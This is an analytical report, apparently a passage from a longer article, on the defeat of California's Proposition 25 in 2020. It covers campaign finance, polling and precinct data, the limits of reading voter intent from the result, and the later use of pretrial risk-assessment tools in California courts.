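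An early version, from May 2019, was available before the vote. In *Determining Pretrial Detention by Algorithm*, an American Bar Association article on the defeat of Proposition 25, Blount (2021) cites it as evidence that judges overruled the lenient default more often for Black people. This finding supports Raphling's and Rahman's distrust of judges but complicates the case against the algorithm, because in Kentucky most of the racial gap came from judges departing from its recommendations. Black defendants also avoided money bail more often with the recommendation than without it.

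Kentucky is also relevant to the Arnold foundation's reply that a tool merely informs. Judges there already had the predictions, but they changed their decisions when they also received advice about what to do. Albright thinks the advice protected them from blame if a released person committed a crime. Advice can also push toward detention. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman, which found that the federal immigration agency's release rates fell by half after it removed recommendations to release. In California, the panel that set the cut-offs would have had a similar influence.

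### Objections from the right and the industry

In the official voter guide, which includes the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 25* and the replies to it, the "no" campaign opened by claiming that the law would end the right to bail for every Californian. It said that people accused of nonviolent crimes could choose to pay for their release, and that the law would take that choice away. Supporters answered that bail is a right only for those who can afford it.

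Opponents had a reasonable legal point, though perhaps not the one they intended. The catch-all ground for detention applied regardless of the charge, which put it in tension with the state constitution's limits on detention without bail. The law's first section restricted detention to what the constitution permits, so courts would probably have had to decide how much of the catch-all could still apply. But a right to release is different from a right to buy a bond, and the constitutional limits also protect people who have no money.

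The campaign's second claim was that Proposition 25 would make the public less safe. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, California courts temporarily set bail at zero for many lower-level offenses to reduce crowding in jails. The campaign called the policy disastrous and warned that Proposition 25 would make it permanent. More than two dozen sheriffs opposed the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system*. One of them, Don Barnes of Orange County, said that 31% of people released in the county under the emergency order had committed new crimes.

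That figure doesn't show whether zero bail increased crime, because Barnes did not say how often people released on bail had offended. JusticeLA drew the opposite conclusion from the same order, that reducing pretrial jail did not increase crime, but it gave no comparison either. A better test comes from Kentucky, where courts automatically released some people arrested for low-level offenses without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the program cut total hours in jail by 43% and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. On this evidence, the industry was right that some people would miss court, and the sheriffs' fear of a crime wave looks exaggerated.

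Supporters said the law had nothing to do with zero bail, and it would indeed have worked differently. The campaign against the law often cited people who were arrested, released and arrested again within hours. But the law barred early release for anyone who was awaiting trial in another case or had broken a condition of release in the past five years, so many repeat offenders would have stayed in jail at least until arraignment.

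The cost argument was stronger. Opponents warned that a new bureaucracy and extra hearings would cost several hundred million dollars a year. The official fiscal summary, reproduced by Ballotpedia, estimated that added state and local costs could reach the mid hundreds of millions, while counties could save in the high tens of millions a year on jails. Supporters told voters that the law would save taxpayers tens of millions, but that figure left out the added costs.

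By ending cash bail, the law would have ended the trade of about 2,500 licensed bail agents in California. David Quintana, a lobbyist for the California Bail Agents Association, said, "You don't eliminate an industry and expect those people to go down quietly." The companies' side spent about $2.8 million collecting signatures. Qualifying for the ballot alone postponed the law by 13 months, from October 2019 to the November 2020 vote. At the 2018 rate, the industry would collect about $600 million in fees over that time. Senator Hertzberg complained that companies could make money for a year simply by delaying the law.

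In the presidential race, Joe Biden's campaign called cash bail "the modern-day debtors' prison", and Donald Trump told a rally in Nevada that ending it releases horrible criminals. In California, Governor Newsom backed the law. The state Democratic Party and many of the top unions did too, according to Reason's *California Voters Will Decide Whether They Want To End Cash Bail*.

### Too many jailed, or too many freed

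The state printed an argument against Proposition 25 that raised fears about both public safety and computers keeping people in jail. It claimed that zero bail had put criminals back on the streets, and it included a warning from Riverside County's sheriff that the law would endanger the public. Retired judge Quentin Kopp asked readers to imagine a relative or close friend "stuck in jail at the mercy of computers and the bureaucracy". He signed the argument with Alice Huffman, president of the California NAACP, and Christine Ward, who led a crime victims' group.

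Both fears could have come true for different people. Someone with savings and an open case might have waited in jail for days instead of buying a bond within hours, while someone poor and accused of shoplifting would have gone home sooner. But the two fears contradict each other as forecasts of the total number in jail. The fiscal summary suggests a modest fall. Supporters wrote in the guide that 46,000 people who could not afford bail cost taxpayers $5 million a day, which is about $109 each. At that rate, a saving of $80 million a year would mean about 2,000 fewer people in jail on an average day. The drop could be larger, since a jail usually saves less than the average cost when one person leaves.

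The guide left out much of the left's case. Its "no" arguments never mentioned preventive detention or the money for probation. Kopp presented the chance to speak to a judge as a safeguard voters would lose, while Human Rights Watch considered judges' power one of the law's worst features. Voters who relied on the guide would have learned that civil rights groups thought the algorithm was biased, but not that many of them also distrusted the judges.

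Supporters struggled to answer both sides at once. They promised that the law would reserve jail space for people "who are actually dangerous and shouldn't be released." This might have reassured a voter worried about crime, but Human Rights Watch objected to judges using predictions to decide who was dangerous.

### Who paid for the campaigns

Ballotpedia's totals show that the "yes" side raised more, about $15.3 million compared with $11.3 million. A few wealthy people supplied most of it.

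| For the law | Amount | Against the law | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Arnold | $5.00 million | Triton Management Services | $3.29 million |
| Connie Ballmer | $3.00 million | Bankers Insurance Company | $1.12 million |
| Steve Ballmer | $3.00 million | AIA Holdings | $1.11 million |
| Patty Quillin | $1.00 million | Lexington National Insurance | $0.89 million |
| Four donors of $0.50 million each | $2.00 million | American Surety Company | $0.88 million |
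| All donors | $15.30 million | All donors | $11.26 million |

Arnold, a former energy trader, had co-founded the foundation that developed the PSA, and his political committee was one of the four $500,000 donors. Steve Ballmer is a former chief executive of Microsoft. The director of the Los Angeles Community Action Network told White that technology money was pouring in because the industry saw profit in people's bodies, but there is little evidence of that motive. The PSA came from a philanthropy, its formula is public, and the Ballmers had given millions to causes concerned with poverty. Arnold did have a different stake in the result, because the vote was partly a verdict on an approach he had funded for years.

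Three committees opposed the law. Bail companies and their insurers financed the largest, which raised $10.7 million, or 95% of the opposition's total. Citizens for Equal Justice for All raised $296,500. The Committee Against Pretrial Racism, whose name echoes the left's argument, raised about $230,000, or 2%.

Ballotpedia found nine editorial positions in favor of Proposition 25, covering ten newspapers, and none against it. The supporters included the *Orange County Register*, in a county whose sheriff and board of supervisors opposed the law. Several editorials acknowledged flaws in the law. The *Press Democrat* answered the claim that risk tools would disadvantage minority defendants by arguing that cash bail already did, so the claim was "hardly an argument for sticking with the present system."

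### Payments to the NAACP president's firm

Huffman was also a paid consultant to the "no" campaign, though the voter guide identified her only as the president of the state NAACP. In September 2020, the news organization CalMatters published an investigation of her campaign work, which KQED republished as *California NAACP President Aids Corporate Prop Campaigns*. Campaign records showed that the "no" side had paid her consulting firm $45,000 by then, and that five ballot campaigns together had paid it more than $1.2 million that year. A later CalMatters report, published by ABC10 as *California NAACP leader resigns amid conflict-of-interest backlash*, put the final payment from the "no" campaign at $200,000 and the total from all five at $1.7 million.

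The arrangement was legal. Huffman declined an interview, but she had previously told reporters that she took only clients whose campaigns matched the organization's positions. CalMatters could not find out how the state organization chose those positions, and an officer of its Oakland chapter said local chapters did not know either. The national NAACP had urged every state to reject money bail. In October, the president of the Santa Monica-Venice branch asked voters to ignore the state organization's endorsements.

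None of this proves that the payments bought the endorsement, and many groups that took no money from bail companies shared Huffman's objection to the algorithm. But voters could not learn from the guide that its most prominent civil rights voice was working for a campaign financed by the bail industry. Jeff Clayton, executive director of the American Bail Coalition, the industry's trade association, said afterward, "It would have been difficult to win without the help of the NAACP." That is only his opinion about voters, but it shows how much the industry valued the endorsement. Huffman announced her resignation that November, citing her health.

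### Reformers who chose different sides

The state's three ACLU affiliates opposed the bill together in 2018 but no longer shared a position by 2020. ACLU SoCal's *Vote For Our Future* (2020) told supporters to vote "no" because the tools were racially and socioeconomically biased and the law gave more money to law enforcement and more power to judges. The affiliate wanted to "make sure we end cash bail the right way."

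The ACLU of Northern California agreed that the law was deeply flawed but stayed neutral because it feared that repeal would, for legal and political reasons, make it much harder to pass a later law against commercial bail. KQED reported that supporters believed a "no" vote would bar legislators from passing another law that completely ended bail. The affiliate had also refused in 2018 to work with bail companies on the referendum.

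Human Rights Watch went further in opposing the law but did not join the industry. "We will not be joining the bail industry's efforts," Raphling told the *Los Angeles Times* when the referendum qualified in January 2019, adding that his organization was not fighting for the law either. By the summer of 2020 it was asking for a "no" vote. Raphling also attacked the bail companies on the same side, telling KQED that they were parasites and "bloodsuckers."

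The reformers disagreed largely about what would follow a defeat. Raphling thought a "yes" would leave California stuck with the new system for at least a generation, whereas a "no" would let legislators start again. Lewis told White that if voters did not end cash bail now, he did not expect to see it end in his lifetime. Both men wanted fewer people in jail and neither liked the tools. They voted differently because they made different guesses about future politics, which the ballot could not record.

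### The shared objection to a computer profile

Blount calls the combination of bail companies and civil rights groups an "unlikely marriage". Both sides objected to letting a computer profile a person. Human Rights Watch wrote that the tools turn facts about someone into a profile and judge them by how similar people behaved. Opponents writing in the voter guide called this "computer-based profiling". Clayton, speaking for the bail companies, said that "racially-biased computer algorithms" would decide who stayed in jail.

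Some opponents objected to the type of tool as well as its bias. Huffman said computer models might be good for recommending songs and movies, but not for deciding who leaves jail. Joe Coto, a former Democratic legislator who led United Latinos Vote, compared the tools to the algorithms technology companies use to target ads. Both comparisons were misleading for a short formula like the PSA, but the law did not name a tool, and courts could have chosen a more complex one from the Judicial Council's list.

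Eric Schweitzer, president of a statewide association of defense lawyers, objected that if an untrustworthy algorithm presumed a client was unsafe, "he can't get out." Under Proposition 25, anyone labeled high risk would have stayed in jail until arraignment.

Civil rights groups and bail companies objected to the risk profile for different reasons. Human Rights Watch wanted to end both the risk assessment tools and cash bail. The bail companies contrasted the tools with bonds and campaigned to keep bonds legal. A "no" vote could give the companies everything they wanted, but it would not remove the tools, because most California counties already used them alongside bail.

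## What the 56 percent "no" vote measured

Californians cast 9,358,226 votes against Proposition 25 and 7,232,380 for it (56.4% to 43.6%), according to the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2020). Another 1,194,545 people, 6.7% of everyone who voted, left the question blank or marked it invalidly. If all of them had voted "yes", the law would still have lost by about 931,000 votes.

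"Yes" won in only 10 of the 58 counties, seven of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. Los Angeles, the largest county, voted 54.7% to 45.3% against. Support was highest in Marin County (61.3%), where 13% of registered voters were Republicans, and lowest in rural Lassen County (18.8%), where 55% were. But registered Democrats outnumbered Republicans almost two to one statewide, and the Democratic Party had endorsed the law, so many Democrats and independents must have voted against it.

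### The lead in the 2019 polls

A year earlier the law had been ahead. The Institute of Governmental Studies at the University of California, Berkeley, polled 3,945 likely voters from September 13 to 18, 2019, and found 39% in favor of upholding the law, 32% in favor of repealing it and 29% undecided, with a margin of error of 2 points (DiCamillo, 2019, *Voters Divided on Referendum to Overturn California’s New Bail Reform Legislation*). CalMatters (2019) noted that Democrats supported the law and Republicans opposed it, and thought this gave supporters an edge.

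The firm Change Research polled 1,565 likely voters online for KQED from December 6 to 10. This time 50% wanted to uphold the law, 28% wanted to overturn it and 22% were undecided, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Support for upholding it was around 60% among Democrats, Asian Americans and people aged 18 to 34, according to KQED's *California Voters Support Ending Cash Bail, New Poll Shows*. Republicans were the only group in which a majority, 54%, favored repeal.

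DiCamillo's title calls the law "bail reform", and KQED described the proposal as replacing cash bail with a system based on risk. If the poll question used similar terms, respondents were not told that a formula would help sort defendants. Different wording might also explain why support was 11 points higher in December than in September, before most voters had seen any campaigning.

The December result is hard to reconcile with the vote because the two sides would have tied at 50% even if every undecided person had voted "no". Either some supporters changed their minds, or the poll overstated support among the people who eventually voted. The September result could match the vote without anyone switching sides, but about 84% of undecided voters would have had to choose "no".

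Between the polls and the vote, the courts issued their emergency zero-bail order, and people across the country protested against police killings of people of color. Then the two campaigns began, with opponents warning about both crime and computers. Neither pollster went back to the same respondents, so nobody can say which of these events changed people's minds, or whether some of the change in support came from differences between the polls.

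No published exit poll appears to have asked voters whether the algorithm was the reason for their vote. The closest is a survey of people who voted early by mail, which began on October 13, 2020 and is reported in Capitol Weekly's *An early-voting survey of the ballot propositions*. Of the respondents who remembered voting on Proposition 25, 60% said they had voted "yes". Early voters leaned heavily Democratic, and the published results don't include reasons for votes on bail.

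The survey did ask people to characterize their votes on two other measures. Among those who voted against Proposition 21, which would have let cities expand rent control, 36% said they were supporting renters. Some of them may have wanted to help tenants but thought the measure would hurt them. Human Rights Watch was asking for the same kind of "no" on bail. But answers given after the vote are of limited use, because many early voters could not remember how they had voted. On Proposition 20, which dealt with criminal sentencing, 41% said they had skipped the question or forgotten their answer, although only 6.2% of ballots in the certified count had no valid vote on it.

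### The same voters on Propositions 17 and 20

The same ballot included two other criminal justice measures. Proposition 17 restored voting rights to people on parole. Proposition 20 would have restricted early parole, allowed felony sentences for some offenses then treated as misdemeanors, and required DNA collection for certain misdemeanors.

| Measure | Yes | No | No valid vote |
|---|---|---|---|
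| 17: voting rights for people on parole | 9,985,568 (58.6%) | 7,069,173 (41.4%) | 4.1% |
| 20: tougher parole and theft rules | 6,385,839 (38.3%) | 10,294,058 (61.7%) | 6.2% |
| 25: uphold the bail law | 7,232,380 (43.6%) | 9,358,226 (56.4%) | 6.7% |

Ballots are secret, so no one can link a person's votes on different measures, but the totals still set a minimum. The tougher rules in Proposition 20 received 6,385,839 votes. Even if all of those voters also voted against the bail law, 2,972,387 of the law's opponents, or 32%, did not vote for Proposition 20. The real number was probably larger, because some people surely voted for both Proposition 20 and the bail law.

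Joe Biden received 11,110,250 votes in California, about 3.9 million more than the bail law did. At most 1.2 million of his voters could have skipped the bail question or marked it invalidly, so at least 2.7 million of his voters, or 24%, voted against the law.

Keramet Reiter, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, thought attacks from both left and right had defeated the bail law in a state that supported progressive reform. Her view, reported in KTVU's *California retains cash bail, rejects punishment rollbacks* (2020), fits these minimums. Millions of people who did not want harsher penalties, or who wanted a Democratic president, still voted against a law that Democrats had written. The totals cannot show whether they objected to the score, the judges' powers, the cost or something else.

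### What precinct results can show

The most detailed study of who voted which way is *From Affirmative Action to Gig Economy* (Lee, Chan and Masuoka, 2021), from the University of California, Los Angeles. It covered nine counties across the Bay Area, Central California and Southern California. The researchers matched each precinct's results with census survey estimates of the race of its voting-age citizens, then compared precincts with large shares of Asian American, Latino, white or Black residents.

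In every county, a precinct counted as heavily white if it was at least 70% white. The usual threshold was 60% for Latino precincts, 50% for Asian American ones and 40% for Black ones, but the researchers lowered it to as little as 30% where too few precincts qualified. The table gives the percentage voting "yes" on Proposition 25 in each type of precinct. Three counties had no heavily Black precincts.

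| County | Asian American | Latino | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alameda | 50 | 54 | 62 | 60 |
| San Francisco | 48 | 52 | 62 | 62 |
| San Mateo | 52 | 58 | 57 | – |
| Santa Clara | 50 | 52 | 53 | – |
| Fresno | 35 | 35 | 33 | 38 |
| Sacramento | 46 | 49 | 38 | 53 |
| Los Angeles | 41 | 46 | 46 | 53 |
| Orange | 41 | 47 | 35 | – |
| San Diego | 45 | 45 | 40 | 45 |

In Los Angeles, 53% voted "yes" in heavily Black precincts, compared with 46% in heavily white ones. In Sacramento, the figures were 53% and 38%. In Alameda, which includes Oakland, support was slightly lower in heavily Black precincts, at 60% compared with 62%. Lee and colleagues concluded that region mattered more than race. Every type of precinct in Alameda supported the law more than any type in Fresno did.

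The bail law trailed Biden by more in heavily Black precincts than in heavily white ones. In Los Angeles, Biden won 89% in heavily Black precincts and the law ran 36 points behind him, while in heavily white precincts he won 69% and the law ran 23 points behind. The gap was also larger in heavily Black precincts in Alameda (31 points compared with 21) and Sacramento (25 compared with 15). In the heavily Black Los Angeles precincts, 86% supported voting rights for people on parole, so the bail law also ran well behind another criminal justice reform. These gaps would be expected if warnings about biased scores had persuaded some voters there, but other objections could have produced the same results.

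The precinct results don't show whether most Black voters in Los Angeles supported the law. Concluding that they did would be an ecological inference, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from the results of the areas they live in. Suppose a precinct has 1,000 voters, of whom 400 are Black, which just meets the threshold, and 530 people vote "yes". Those 530 could include all 400 Black voters or none of them, since the precinct has 600 other voters. The precinct's 53% is therefore compatible with any level of Black support from 0% to 100%.

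The range narrows as a group's share of voters rises. In another invented precinct, 700 of 1,000 voters are white and 460 people vote "yes". Even if all 300 other voters vote "yes", the remaining 160 "yes" votes must come from white voters. White support is therefore between 160 and 460 of 700 voters, or 23% to 66%. This range is narrower, but still too wide to tell whether most white voters supported the law.

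Analysts can get a single number by assuming that support among Black voters is the same in every precinct, and that support among other voters is too. If one precinct is 40% Black and votes 50% "yes", and another is 80% Black and votes 60% "yes", a straight line through the two points predicts 65% support in an all-Black precinct. The assumption can easily fail, because neighborhoods also differ in income, age and party, and people may vote like those around them.

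Lee and colleagues did not make this calculation, and they warned that their analysis does not show how particular types of people voted. Some of their groups were also small. Sacramento's seven heavily Black precincts cast 3,624 ballots, compared with 234,762 in its heavily white ones. One entry in the appendix must be wrong, because it lists 5.9 million ballots from heavily Latino precincts in Los Angeles County, where only 4.3 million were cast in total. The vote shares may still be correct, but the error is another reason not to rely much on small differences.

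### Rival explanations

The "no" vote is weak evidence that people wanted to keep bail as it was. Some voters liked cash bail, but the roughly 30% of likely voters who wanted to repeal the law in 2019 polls would have needed many others to reach 56%. Laurie Levenson, a professor at Loyola Law School and former federal prosecutor, told KTVU that many people who opposed cash bail feared its replacement could be worse. Even John Lovell, a lobbyist for law enforcement groups on the winning side, said in Piedmont Exedra's *What the failure of Prop. 25 means for racial justice in California* (2020) that bail schedules needed work. He thought people awaiting trial should have some incentive to return, but left open whether it had to be money.

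Fear of crime surely influenced part of the vote. In the KQED poll, 43% of likely voters felt less safe in their neighborhoods than three years earlier, and only 10% felt safer. The counties that most supported Proposition 20's tougher rules, including Lassen (60.4% in favor), also tended to reject the bail law heavily. But the state as a whole rejected Proposition 20 by a wider margin than the bail law. Magnus Lofstrom of the Public Policy Institute of California thought voters may have worried about increasing racial disparities. The consultant for Proposition 20's campaign blamed its defeat on a failure to educate enough voters, so the "no" on that measure also had more than one possible meaning.

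The official title and summary included the high estimate of added spending, which could have mattered to voters during a recession. But the same electorate narrowly approved $5.5 billion in bonds for stem cell research. People may be more willing to borrow for medical research than to pay for a new jail release system.

Senator Hertzberg thought voters were unsure whether "yes" or "no" meant change. The petition's official title, which appears in the California Secretary of State's *Referendum to Overturn a 2018 Law That Replaced Money Bail System* (2019), could have led voters to think that "yes" meant overturning the law, when it meant keeping it. But the ballot summary began by explaining that a "yes" vote approved the law and a "no" vote rejected it. Confusion could also have produced mistaken votes on both sides, including "yes" votes from supporters of cash bail.

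The early-voting survey described the measure as asking whether voters wanted to keep the cashless bail law, and the share of "yes" answers was 16 points higher than in the final count. That was the largest gap of all twelve measures, as one might expect if people had misread the ballot. But the gap was 15 points for Proposition 18, which would have let some 17-year-olds vote in primaries and had no double negative. A sample that leaned Democratic could produce both gaps without any confusion.

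Hertzberg also blamed the law's position as the last of twelve measures, and other supporters argued that tired voters tend to skip such questions or vote "no". Proposition 25 did have the highest share of ballots without a valid vote. But the share was only slightly lower, at 6.2%, for Proposition 24, the measure just before it, which voters approved by 56.2% to 43.8%. In Capitol Weekly's 2016 online test of a 17-measure ballot, 945 people answered the first question and 933 were still answering at the end. That test suggests people keep going, but it can't show whether they become more likely to vote "no". To change the result, tiredness would have had to turn at least 1.06 million people from "yes" to "no", or about one in nine of those who voted "no". Tiredness probably lost the law some votes, but hardly that many.

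The evidence about distrust of scores is the thinnest. Supporters named a year of controversy over the algorithms as one reason for the defeat, but they had no figures. The ballot title and summary described a system "based on a determination of public safety and flight risk" and did not mention an algorithm, a computer or a score. Someone who read only the ballot would not have known that an algorithm was involved. Voters could learn about it from the official guide, where it was one of the opponents' main arguments, or from the campaigns and the news.

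Critics on the left also objected to more than the score. Alicia Virani, who worked on criminal justice at the UCLA School of Law, told Piedmont Exedra that the measure seemed to be moving toward "mass surveillance" because probation departments would have grown. That objection would have applied even if judges had made every decision without a computer. Distrust of algorithms probably explains some of the "no" votes, but the count, polls and precinct results don't show how many.

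### One question about three systems

The vote on Proposition 25 could not have shown what voters thought of risk scores, even if every voter had fully understood the law. Voters had to give one yes-or-no answer on both ending cash bail and using risk scores, although a state could adopt either without the other.

Suppose, to simplify, that there are three possible systems. Under "cash bail", people pay for release. Under "score", a risk assessment tool sorts people and judges hear the remaining cases. Under "hearing only", a judge decides on release without money or a score. The numbers below are invented.

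| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Cash bail | Score | Hearing only |
| 25% | Hearing only | Cash bail | Score |
| 40% | Score | Hearing only | Cash bail |

A ballot like Proposition 25 offers these voters a choice between cash bail and the score. The first two groups prefer cash bail, so "no" wins 60% to 40%. In a vote between cash bail and hearings, the last two groups would both choose hearings, which would win 65% to 35%. In a vote between the score and hearings, the score would win 75% to 25%, because people who favor cash bail rank the score second.

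So the score beats hearings, hearings beat cash bail, and cash bail beats the score. This circular result, known as the Condorcet paradox, can occur even when every voter ranks the options consistently. Whoever chooses the two options on the ballot therefore also chooses the winner. In this electorate, the legislature's decision to pair the end of cash bail with a score would keep cash bail in place, although almost two-thirds of voters prefer hearings to cash bail.

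The 60% "no" vote would also be misleading about voters' views of algorithms, because 35 of those 60 points would come from voters who think a score is better than a hearing without one, and only 25 from voters who rank the score last.

If the 35% who like cash bail best instead put hearings second and the score third, the ballot result is still 60% to 40% against the law, because these voters prefer cash bail to the score either way. But 60% of voters now also prefer hearings to the score, so a majority ranks the score below both alternatives. Someone who saw only the vote could not tell this electorate, which rejects scores, from the earlier one, which prefers them to hearings.

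Nobody knows which of these invented electorates is more like California's. The real choices were also more complicated, because most counties already used scores alongside bail and some reformers based their votes on guesses about future politics. A poll in which people ranked several systems could have distinguished between the possibilities, but neither of the published 2019 results came from a ranking question.

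### How each side read the result

The bail industry treated the vote as support for bail. Topo Padilla, president of the Golden State Bail Agents Association, said in Capital & Main's *A Criminal Justice Split Decision* (2020) that voters had chosen not to replace a constitutional right with a taxpayer-funded government program. Jeffrey Clayton of the American Bail Coalition called the result "a generationally significant moment", but he told KTVU that his side wanted to work with the measure's supporters on other changes to bail, as long as those changes did not abolish it.

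Opponents on the left saw the result differently. Community groups said voters "took heed of our alarms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 25, which would have abolished California’s cash bail system, is rejected* (2020). Lex Steppling, co-chair of the Committee Against Pretrial Racism, was relieved rather than celebratory, because he thought a flawed but decent bill had become a horrific one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group, focused on the tools. The headline of EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) accurately describes the legal effect, since the "no" vote removed the mandate, but it goes beyond the evidence if read as a claim about why people voted that way.

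Others saw a broader defeat for reform. KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* (2020) called the result a dismissal of reformers' efforts to rethink criminal justice over the past decade. The votes on Propositions 17 and 20 make that interpretation hard to accept. Lenore Anderson, whose group Californians for Safety and Justice had backed the bail law, cited those votes as proof that Californians no longer believed they could jail their way to safety. She treated Proposition 25 as an exception, a view that is convenient for a supporter of the law but fits the vote totals better than KQED's.

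Hertzberg saw a divide between people who had been through the compromises of 2017 and 2018 and doubters who arrived in 2020. His account leaves out the ACLU and Human Rights Watch, which both objected in August 2018. He also thought the industry was "on oxygen", and the campaign for the law promised to keep fighting.

Bonta, the law's co-author, was more worried about what other legislators would conclude. He told KTVU that they could not legally pass a substantially similar law now that voters had rejected this one. He also expected a "chilling effect", because some of his colleagues would think that voters had spoken and that the bail industry had proved its power.

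## Risk scores in California after the vote

Bonta expected the defeat of Proposition 25 to discourage other legislators from trying again, but they still funded risk scores. The "no" vote repealed Senate Bill 10 and left the rest of the law, which allowed the tools, unchanged. Most counties already used risk scores alongside bail. On election day, 17 courts were also running state-funded pilots, and by 2025 every court in the state used a tool.

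### Pilots that began before the vote

The referendum put Senate Bill 10 on hold in January 2019. That summer, the legislature set aside $75 million for pilot programs in which judges would use risk scores. According to the Judicial Council of California's final report on the pilots, *Pretrial Pilot Program* (2023), the council chose 16 projects, including one in Los Angeles and one shared by two small counties. Twelve expanded or improved programs that courts already had. All 16 were running by June 30, 2020, four months before the vote.

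County probation staff ran a risk tool on people booked into jail, and a judge or other judicial officer used the result to decide on release at or before arraignment. Courts could pick any tool whose factors, points and supporting studies were public, but could not modify it. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) accounted for 82% of the assessments. In Los Angeles, software scored each person during booking.

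The pilots had to work within existing law, so bail remained available and a risk label alone could not require release or detention, as it could have under Senate Bill 10. Like the rejected law, the pilots funded probation departments, which spent 74% of the money. Human Rights Watch had urged a "no" vote partly to keep such funds from probation.

The pilots assessed 422,151 people, but judges considered far fewer for release. Many had already left on bail or without charges, and others were not eligible. Outside Los Angeles, the projects assessed 152,401 people and recorded 64,209 decisions on release, 22,885 of them in favor. In Los Angeles, judges considered 109,657 of 269,750 people before arraignment and released 6,561, or 6% of those considered. The Los Angeles figures leave out decisions at arraignment, so the number of releases there was higher.

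### What the pilots changed

Council staff estimated the effects by comparing people booked before and after each court started its pilot. The table shows the estimated changes for people who left jail without paying, either on a promise to return or with monitoring.

| Outcome | Misdemeanors | Felonies |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a promise or with monitoring | +5.7 | +8.8 |
| New arrest or booking before the case ended | −5.8 | −2.4 |
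| Missed court | −6.8 | +2.5 |

The council calls these changes percentages, but its figures on race fit together best as percentage points. Before the pilots, Black people booked for misdemeanors were 1.2 points less likely than white people to get this kind of release. The pilots raised the rate by 9 points for Black people and 4.8 points for white people. Subtracting the original 1.2-point gap from the 4.2-point difference between those increases gives the 3-point lead for Black people that the council reports.

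The gap between Hispanic and white people booked for misdemeanors also began at 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant afterward. For felonies, the pilots increased release by similar amounts for all racial groups. These results suggest that racial disparities in release narrowed, at least for minor charges, although opponents had warned that scores would worsen them. The results do not show whether the scores were equally fair to each group.

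The pandemic makes all these estimates uncertain. The courts started their pilots between August 2019 and June 2020, as arrests and jail policies were changing everywhere. The analysis excluded people who were out on release in the first half of 2020 and adjusted for the county, the seriousness of the charge, local zero-bail policies and how many residents were leaving home each day. But the council had no data from counties without a pilot, so it acknowledged that it could not be fully certain of the program's effect. The council's news release, *Pretrial Programs Released More Defendants Before Trial, Decreased Rearrest Rates*, attributed these changes to the programs and left out that warning.

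Even a perfect comparison would not have isolated the effect of the score, because the pilots also paid for court reminders, transport, mental health workers, longer hours and software that let judges sign orders from home. In Alameda County, 47% of people released on a promise to appear came to court in 2019. The rate rose to 70% after probation staff began texting and calling people in January 2020, and to 87% after they started checking phone numbers. The pandemic could also have affected those rates, but the increase fits Koepke's argument that people with high scores may come to court if someone reminds them.

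### Checking the tools in public

Senator Hertzberg also wrote Senate Bill 36, the 2019 disclosure law that Bonta had offered as a remedy for biased scores. It survived the referendum because it was a separate statute. According to the Judicial Council of California's web page *Pretrial Release*, every pretrial agency had until July 1, 2021, to validate its tool, which means checking the scores against what people later did. The council must also publish yearly data on outcomes and possible bias in state-funded programs.

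The council's own validation, published in September 2022, covered four tools. On a standard measure of how well a tool ranks people by risk, all four scored well for missed hearings and new arrests, but their scores for violent arrests were mostly only fair. Accuracy differed somewhat by race and gender, with no consistent pattern across tools.

The validation also showed that people with the same score had new arrests more often in California. The hypothetical 22-year-old accused of stealing a motorcycle had a new-arrest score of 5 on the PSA. Among people with that score, 45% had a new arrest in the national cases used to build the tool, compared with 62% in the pilot counties. For a score of 1, the rates were 9% and 15%. Longer waits probably explain part of the difference, since felony cases took an average of 174 days to finish after the pandemic began, up from 95 before.

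Tuolumne County took part in the pilots, but a judge using its 2024 release grid would see only the national rate. Tuolumne's own rate may be different again. Publishing a validation lets researchers and defense lawyers find such a discrepancy, but it doesn't add the new figure to the grid the judge uses.

### A program in every county

Legislators extended the program to all 58 trial courts in the Budget Act of 2021. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* (2025), the council approved $137.9 million for the courts in October 2021, and later budgets provided $70 million a year. The act's stated purpose, which does not mention risk scores, was to help judges impose "the least restrictive conditions" that would protect the public and bring people back to court, and to pay for monitoring.

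The Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026) gives the latest figures, for July 2024 to June 2025. Thirty-seven counties use the PSA or are moving to it, ten use a tool from Ohio, and ten use versions of one from Virginia. San Diego uses the California Pretrial Assessment. Counties that chose the PSA said it needs no interview and saves staff time. Staff across the state produced 191,381 risk reports that year, and judges ordered monitoring in 50,938 cases.

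More people were still released on bail than by judges. The table covers people who left jail to await the outcome of a new case. It excludes Los Angeles, which was changing its computer system.

| Way out of jail | Within two days | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail released the person on a signed promise | 128,231 | 3,841 | 132,072 |
| Person paid bail | 70,038 | 12,351 | 82,389 |
| Judge released the person on a promise | 20,408 | 23,848 | 44,256 |
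| Judge released the person with monitoring | 8,819 | 13,687 | 22,506 |

Judges who had a risk report released 66,762 people, about 24% of the total, while 29% were released on bail. In the first two days, more than twice as many people got out on bail as were released by judges. Part of the reason is probably that only 29 courts let judges release people before arraignment.

The council expected the program's funding to fall from $63.95 million in 2025–26 to $48.95 million in 2026–27. Courts planned to cut back on early review by judges and on checking what defendants could afford to pay. Meanwhile, demand for risk reports is growing. In November 2024, voters passed Proposition 36, which lets prosecutors charge some drug and theft cases as felonies. The council says this seems to be bringing more felony cases into jails, and each new case can require a report.

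### What the courts did to bail

The "no" campaign had promised to protect the right to bail. In 2021, the year after the vote, the California Supreme Court ruled in *In re Humphrey* that jailing people solely because they cannot afford bail violates their rights to equal protection and due process. Kenneth Humphrey's case had already produced the 2018 appeals court ruling on ability to pay.

Under the ruling, judges should first consider releasing the person on a promise, and then consider conditions that cost nothing, such as check-ins or stay-away orders. If a judge concludes that money is reasonably necessary, the amount must be one the person can reasonably afford, unless there is a valid reason to detain them. Judges must also put their findings on the record. Fresno County responded by adding a financial questionnaire to its risk reports, which now cover a defendant's income as well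 as their predicted risk.

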